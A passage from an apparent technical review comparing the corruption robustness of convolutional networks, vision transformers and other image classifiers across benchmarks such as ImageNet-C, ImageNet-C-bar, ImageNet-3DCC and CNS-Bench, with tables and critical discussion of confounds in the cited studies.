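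| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Ratio | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.0 | 38.8 | 0.51 | 76.7 |
| With the DeiT recipe | 79.0 | 43.9 | 0.56 | 69.7 |
| Squeeze-and-excite added | 79.8 | 50.1 | 0.63 | 63.1 |
| Strided convolution added | 80.2 | 52.1 | 0.65 | 61.6 |
| ViT-S, DeiT recipe | 79.9 | 58.0 | 0.73 | 56.2 |

The ViT-S is still almost six points ahead of the improved ResNet-50 on corrupted images, although the ResNet is slightly larger and slightly more accurate on clean ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the advantage may come from self-attention.

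The intermediate steps make that conclusion less certain. When the networks share only the training recipe, the gap on corrupted images is 14.1 points. The two small design changes to the ResNet reduce it to 5.9, although neither lets the network pass information between positions the way a transformer does. Other differences, such as normalization and patch size, could therefore explain some or all of the remaining gap.

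Squeeze-and-excite is the most interesting step because it raises corrupted accuracy by 6.2 points and clean accuracy by only 0.8. Few collection studies record this attribute. For the last step, Zhou and colleagues say that strided convolution replaced average pooling, which they call the default in ResNet-50. But the standard ResNet-50 has max pooling in its stem and already uses strided convolution between stages, so it is unclear which layers changed. The gain is therefore little evidence for or against Kim and colleagues' finding that average pooling helps in the stem.

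They also claim that global attention is more robust than ConvNeXt, but the evidence is weak. Their DeiT-S keeps 72.7% of its clean accuracy under corruption, compared with 72.0% for ConvNeXt-T. ConvNeXt-T is more accurate on corrupted images, at 59.1% compared with 58.1%, though it is also the larger network.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, tried to build a convolutional network that matches a transformer. They trained every network with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept computation close to that of DeiT-S. They started from four versions of ResNet that use depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately. These matched DeiT-S on clean images but made more mistakes on corrupted ones.

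They then replaced the ResNet stem with a ViT-style patch stem. The rows for the modified ResNets are averages over the four versions. The paper reports ImageNet-C error, apparently without dividing by AlexNet's errors, and the table converts it to accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 48.8 |
| Modified ResNets, usual stem | 79.8 | 51.3 |
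| Modified ResNets, patch 4 | 79.9 | 50.6 |
| Modified ResNets, patch 8 | 79.8 | 53.6 |
| Modified ResNets, patch 16 | 78.1 | 56.4 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 57.2 |

Increasing the patch size from 4 to 16 raises accuracy on corrupted images by almost six points and lowers accuracy on clean images by almost two. This supports the claim that larger patches help. The published ViTs support it less, since patch 32 had lower accuracy on noisy images than patch 16 in all nine of Kim and colleagues' pairs. The best patch size may lie between 4 and 32, or it may depend on the network and the corruption.

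However, changing the patch size also changes other parts of the network. Wang, Bai and colleagues removed some of the later downsampling steps to keep the final feature map at 7×7. With patch 16, the first three stages all work on a 14×14 grid, so the network is nearly isotropic. It also has extra blocks in the third stage to keep computation the same. The patch-4 stem avoids most of these changes because it shrinks the image by the same factor as the usual ResNet stem, and it brings no gain. Cutting an image into patches therefore doesn't seem to help by itself. The benefit comes with larger patches, coarser early stages or added depth, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

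Larger kernels inside the blocks generally improved both clean accuracy and robustness, up to a point. In depthwise convolutions, enlarging the kernel from 3×3 to 13×13 usually adds only 0.3 billion operations, compared with 4.6 billion for the whole DeiT-S.

Each block has three activation layers. Removing all but the best-placed one lowered ImageNet-C error by 0.6 to 2.4 points in three of the four versions and raised it by 0.4 points in the fourth. Keeping the wrong one could raise the error by 17 points. The position of activation layers can therefore matter far more than their number, so recording only the number as a design attribute can be misleading.

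The final network, Robust-ResNet, combines these changes and reaches 57.7% on ImageNet-C, half a point above DeiT-S. This shows that a network without attention can match a small transformer. It is weaker evidence that convolution is better, because Wang, Bai and colleagues chose the patch sizes, kernels and activation layers after seeing results on the same benchmarks, while DeiT-S had no such tuning.

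The results also depend on which common recipe is used. On corrupted images, ResNet-50 is 11 points ahead of ViT-B/16 with the RobustART recipe but 8 to 14 points behind a small transformer with the DeiT recipe. Results can differ even between studies that use the same named recipe. With the DeiT recipe, ResNet-50 classifies 43.9% of corrupted images correctly in Zhou and colleagues' study and 48.8% in the other study, where its clean accuracy is slightly lower. This five-point difference is as large as many of the design effects that the collections are supposed to measure.

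### Fine-tuning 40 pretrained networks

Another approach is to train every network with the same procedure but tune the settings separately for each one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* did this for 40 pretrained networks with 19 architectures. It compared the two adversarial loss functions already mentioned and three training protocols: 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, five epochs of full fine-tuning, and 50 epochs of training only the final layer. The six datasets were small and covered objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images.

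The study measured accuracy on clean test images, images with adversarial changes at three different size limits, and images with common corruptions. The 11 types of corruption were snow, two kinds of noise, three kinds of blur, contrast, brightness, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion.

With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a convolutional network did best on all six datasets. The best network overall was a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22k (another name for the full ImageNet-21k collection), and hybrids of convolution and attention came second and third. Among networks with 5 to 10 million parameters, hybrids did best.

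The overall score adds up how each of the 80 combinations of network and loss function ranked on 30 pairs of dataset and image type. The winning ConvNeXt-B had an average rank of about 4. But 18 of the 30 pairs use adversarial images and only six use common corruptions, so a network could win with mediocre results on corrupted images. Accuracies on the five image types were strongly correlated, however, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8.

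ConvNeXt-B is the only convolutional architecture among the large networks, while the attention group includes ViT, Swin and EVA-02. The result agrees with other evidence that ConvNeXt is a strong design, but it is weaker evidence about convolution in general. The starting checkpoints also came from different pretraining recipes and datasets, so fine-tuning them the same way controls only the last part of each network's training.

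### Predicting corruption error from the weights

The studies above relate corruption error to a short list of design attributes. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) instead predicts it from a network's trained weights. The paper represents each network as a graph in which channels are nodes and weights are links. A second neural network processes this graph, combines the nodes of each layer or block into one, and outputs a predicted mCE without running the original network on any images.

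They trained 1,600 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random seed, and used checkpoints from five points in each run. They also fine-tuned 728 ViT-S/16 networks on CIFAR-100, starting from five pretrained checkpoints. All checkpoints from a run went into the same data split, so the predictor was tested on runs that were not in its training data. The mean corruption error (mCE) covers 19 corruptions and uses a ResNet-18 as its reference instead of AlexNet.

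| Predictor | ResNet-18, Kendall correlation | ResNet-18, $R^2$ | ViT-S/16, Kendall correlation | ViT-S/16, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics of each layer's weights | 0.864 | 0.934 | 0.899 | 0.959 |
| Graph network without layer grouping | 0.867 | 0.934 | 0.873 | 0.918 |
| Graph network with layer grouping | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.982 |

The predictor is very accurate, with a Kendall correlation of 0.870, which means it puts about 93.5% of pairs of checkpoints in the right order. For ResNet-18, though, this elaborate method is barely better than simple statistics. With only a tenth of the training checkpoints, the simple statistics had the highest Kendall correlation of all the methods.

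Accurate prediction doesn't explain why one network is more robust than another. Learning rate and weight decay affect the size of the weights, so the predictor may detect how a network was trained without identifying anything that makes it robust. It may also predict general quality, since some checkpoints come from early in training or from poor settings and will tend to have high error on both clean and corrupted images. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues don't compare their method with a prediction from clean accuracy alone. That comparison would show how much of the result is specific to corruptions.

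The experiment also can't measure the effect of a design attribute, because the networks in each mCE test share an architecture and differ only in training, like the 48 ResNet-50 checkpoints. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built a third collection of ViTs with different widths, depths and MLP sizes, all derived from the same eight pretrained ViT-B/16 checkpoints. One version of their method predicted clean accuracy with a Kendall correlation of 0.863 on architectures it had not been trained on, but they report no mCE predictions for that collection.

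## Whether the findings hold for other corruptions

Most of the results so far are averages over the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C, or come from Gaussian noise alone. Someone who wants a classifier for motion-blurred photographs can't assume that either kind of result applies to them.

### Opposite effects in one average

ImageNet-C has three noise types and four types each of blur, weather and digital corruption. Suppose a design change raises accuracy by 8 points on every noise type and lowers it by 6 on every blur type. The average change is then

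$$\frac{3\times8-4\times6}{15}=0$$

A gain on a single corruption also nearly disappears. Six extra points on Gaussian noise raise the average by only 0.4.

The original results of Hendrycks and Dietterich already have large differences of this kind. The mean errors below, in percent, are calculated from their relative scores and AlexNet's errors, and rounding could shift them by a few tenths of a percentage point.

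| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 90.1 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 70.6 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 95.8 | 81.4 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 88.2 | 75.8 | 66.7 | 68.5 |

VGG-11's error is 12.5 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images and about 10 points lower on weather corruptions, but only 2 points lower on noise and digital corruptions. Within the digital group, VGG-11's error is almost 12 points lower than AlexNet's on low contrast but about 5 points higher on pixelation.

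Anti-aliasing adds a small blur filter before a network discards positions to shrink its feature map. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) reports that it lowered error on every ImageNet-C corruption except pixelation and blur, possibly because the filter removes fine detail, which helps when that detail is mostly noise but not when the image has already lost it. The overall mCE fell, so a user with an out-of-focus camera who relied on that figure could choose this design even though it did not lower error on blur.

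The robustness gap between transformers and convolutional networks varies across corruptions, more often in size than in direction. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared ViTs with ResNets pretrained on the same data. After pretraining on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images, the ViTs were more robust to most individual corruptions.

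Their results also help check the patch-size finding, which Kim and colleagues tested only on Gaussian noise. They include six pairs of ViTs with patches of 16 and 32 pixels, two pairs for each pretraining dataset. The model with 16-pixel patches is more accurate on corrupted images in all six pairs, by 3.9 points on average. The model with 32-pixel patches loses fewer points from clean to corrupted images in the two pairs trained on ImageNet-1k, but more in the other four. The higher accuracy of small patches on noisy images therefore seems to extend to the ImageNet-C average, but models with large patches don't consistently have a smaller drop.

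### Two benchmarks with different corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built ImageNet-C-bar from corruptions unlike those of ImageNet-C. They started with 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and noise. To measure how similar two corruptions are, they used the last hidden layer of a trained network, $\hat f$, and calculated the average change that a corruption $t$ makes to its features:

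$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

Mintun and colleagues treated two corruptions as similar if they change the features in similar ways. They generated many candidate sets of corruptions with about the same average error as ImageNet-C, then kept the ten types that were least similar to it. These include checkerboards that cover parts of the image, bright sparkles, wave patterns and distortion like that of light through water. One of the ten, a form of blue noise, is much like ImageNet-C's impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues say the similarity measure may have failed there.

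An ordinary ResNet-50 has almost the same error on both benchmarks, 58.1% and 57.7%. Special augmentation helps less on the new benchmark, and how much it helps depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark contains. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about 2 points on inverse sparkles. Without the blue noise and the checkerboards, two other augmentation methods, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian, would have almost no advantage over ordinary training.

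Differences between networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation carried over better. Mintun and colleagues tested five.

| Network | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on web images | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| ViT-S | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |

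The five networks rank in the same order on both tests, except that ResNeSt-50 and ViT-S, which are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, swap places. But with so few networks, mostly far apart in performance, the order could hardly have changed much.

ImageNet-3DCC aims for realism instead of novelty. Its makers, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, point out that ImageNet-C applies effects such as blur uniformly, without regard to how far away objects are. In a real photograph, fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If $d$ is the distance to an object and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog, the share of its light that reaches the camera is

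$$t=e^{-\beta d}$$

Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. If 80% of the light from an object 5 metres away gets through, only 41% gets through from one 20 metres away. ImageNet has no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with a neural network and used the estimates to create fog, motion blur that is weaker for distant objects, and images with only the near or far part in focus. Their benchmark also includes corruptions that don't need depth, such as low-light noise and reduced colour precision.

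To check the depth estimates, they corrupted images of indoor scenes using estimated depth and again using the known true depth. A test network's errors on the two sets of images had a correlation of 0.79. The network predicted the orientation of surfaces, so the check is less direct for image classification.

### How rankings change across the three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested the networks in their survey on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC. The mCE values in their table of 24 networks trained on ImageNet-1k give a rank correlation of 0.97 between ImageNet-C and each of the other two benchmarks, and 0.91 between ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC. The same eight networks rank in the top eight on all three benchmarks, but in a different order.

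| Network | Rank on ImageNet-C | Rank on ImageNet-C-bar | Rank on ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2-L | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| VOLO-D5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| MViTv2-B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| VOLO-D4 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| MaxViT-L | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| MaxViT-B | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| VOLO-D3 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| MaxViT-S | 8 | 5 | 8 |

All eight are transformers or hybrids with attention, and they are the eight most accurate networks on clean images. Much of the high correlation is therefore due to clean accuracy. Among these eight, the rank correlation between ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC is −0.24. MaxViT-L's mCE is 8 points lower than VOLO-D5's on ImageNet-C-bar but almost 6 points higher on ImageNet-3DCC.

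Lower in the table, CoAtNet-0, a hybrid of convolution and attention, beats ResNet-50 by 7 points on ImageNet-C and 10 on ImageNet-C-bar, but loses by almost 6 on ImageNet-3DCC. Researchers who used only one of these benchmarks could conclude that adding attention helps or that it hurts, depending on which one they chose.

The finding that Swin handles corruption worse than isotropic transformers may also depend on the benchmark. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ViT-L/16 has a slightly lower mCE than Swin-L on ImageNet-C (39.7 against 41.7), but Swin-L has lower error on ImageNet-C-bar (34.5 against 41.9) and ImageNet-3DCC (43.1 against 45.3). Swin-L has two-thirds as many parameters, though its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher. The training recipes may differ too, so the reversal can't be attributed to the layout alone.

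### Changes that grow gradually

The generator behind *CNS-Bench* is Stable Diffusion, which can apply changes that ordinary image processing can't imitate well. The benchmark's makers trained a small add-on to it for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and the 14 changes, eight of which are styles, such as cartoon or tattoo. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $\Delta$ for the add-on, the generator runs with

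$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\Delta$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the change. The add-on is switched off during the first quarter of the generation process, when the layout forms, so the object usually keeps its shape as the snow or the cartoon style increases. Automatic filters then remove pictures that no longer seem to contain the right object.

The architecture comparison uses five networks of roughly similar size, all trained with supervision on ImageNet-1k. Errors are relative to AlexNet's, as in mCE and relative mCE.

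| Network | Accuracy without change (%) | Accuracy at the strongest change (%) | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-B | 91 | 80 | 0.371 | 0.574 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 91 | 79 | 0.396 | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 79 | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 73 | 0.498 | 0.790 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 69 | 0.569 | 0.926 |

*CNS-Bench* ranks state-space models first based on the last column, but ConvNeXt-B has the lowest ordinary corruption error. ConvNeXt-B starts with higher accuracy and loses more, so mCE and relative mCE disagree here for the same reason as before. The gap between the two transformers, DeiT3-B and ViT-B, is much larger than the gaps among the top three networks. The two have nearly the same architecture, so most of that gap probably comes from training.

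Pretraining matters even more. A ViT-B/16 that OpenAI trained as part of CLIP and that was later fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k has a corruption error of only 0.282. Some of that advantage could come from the benchmark, since CLIP was used to help filter its images.

The models' ranking can also change as $s$ grows, which the averages don't show. With the painting style, ViT loses the least accuracy at a low strength and the most at a high one. ConvNeXt fails suddenly at a strength of about 1.5, while DeiT3's failures increase gradually. With the cartoon style, the ranking is the same at every strength. Rankings also changed when the group tested seven strengths of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so averaging over severities can hide differences, as averaging over corruption types can.

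Generated images may be too easy to be a good test. ResNet-18 classifies 90% of the unchanged images correctly and ResNet-152 only 89%, although the deeper network is normally far more accurate on ImageNet photographs. All of these ResNets were trained with the A1 recipe, and they still classify more than 70% of the images correctly under the strongest change. This is another reason to doubt the near-zero corruption scores that Hesse and colleagues reported for A1.

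VMamba's lead is also less clear on ImageNet-C. In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024), the tiny version beats comparable transformers by 5.9 points of mCE, and the small version beats Swin-S by 5.6. The base versions are either only about a point better than the best transformer of their size or worse than it. Malik and colleagues found no improvement from the small version to the base one. Their mCE, measured relative to ResNet-50, is 65.1 for the tiny VMamba, 53.1 for the small one and 53.8 for the base one. (The column headings for mCE and for accuracy on natural shifts appear to be swapped in their table.) A state-space design may therefore help small networks most.

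### Sketches, renditions and other natural shifts

A natural shift replaces the test photographs with new pictures that people have taken or made. ImageNet-R, for example, contains renditions such as paintings and embroidery, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. A corrupted image is still an altered version of the original photograph, but a sketch may share only the object's outline with a photograph.

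Results from Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that a design that does better on one kind of test may not do better on the other. The models in each pair have similar clean accuracy and the same pretraining data, although the ResNet in the last two rows is more than twice as large as the ViT.

| Pretraining data | Networks compared | ViT's lead, clean (points) | ViT's lead, ImageNet-C (points) | ViT's lead, ImageNet-R (points) |
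|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101 | −0.1 | +2.0 | −1.1 |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, three times as wide | −0.1 | +6.0 | +4.0 |
| JFT-300M | ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, three times as wide | −0.8 | +3.5 | −2.4 |

The ViT is ahead on corruptions in every row, but it leads on renditions only with ImageNet-21k.

Hesse and colleagues measured robustness to corruptions and to other domains for their matched groups. Their score for other domains combines results on ImageNet-R, sketches, stylized pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes. Both scores are relative to clean accuracy.

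| Change | Corruptions | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks to transformers | 0.62 to 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, convolutional networks | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.60 |
| ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, transformers | 0.69 to 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Ordinary to adversarial training | 0.66 to 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Standard to vision-language models | 0.62 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 1.00 |

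The transformers' average advantage is about the same on both scores. More training data helps convolutional networks only on corruptions, and adversarial training has opposite effects on the two scores, though these differences are small. The vision-language models differ far more between the two scores. Some of these test sets have far fewer classes than ImageNet, so the models' score of 1.00 doesn't mean that silhouettes are as easy for them to classify as photographs.

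One CLIP model, the ViT-L/14, is an example of how much measured robustness can depend on the test. Feuer and colleagues gave it two scores, each the percentage of its clean accuracy that it kept, and the next table gives the accuracies behind them. The table also includes a supervised ViT and a large EfficientNet trained partly on 300 million unlabelled images with Noisy Student. The middle columns are plain accuracies in percent.

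| Network | Clean | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ImageNet-C | Stylized pictures | Natural score | Artificial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.2 | 87.7 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 35.5 | 93.8 | 67.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 88.3 | 74.7 | 47.6 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| ViT-L/16, 384 pixels | 85.2 | 54.8 | 43.3 | 70.5 | 40.0 | 66.2 | 70.9 |

CLIP is the best of the three on natural shifts by a wide margin and the worst on artificial ones. Feuer and colleagues suggest that data augmentation may have helped the Noisy Student network with artificial shifts, and that similar augmentation might improve CLIP.

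The artificial score is an average of very different tests. Two-thirds of it comes from ImageNet-C, which Feuer and colleagues ran twice, once with stored images and once with corruptions applied during testing. The rest comes from stylized pictures. CLIP keeps 78% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C but only 47% on the stylized pictures. Hesse and colleagues count stylized pictures as another domain, so the two groups would disagree about which kind of robustness CLIP lacks on them.
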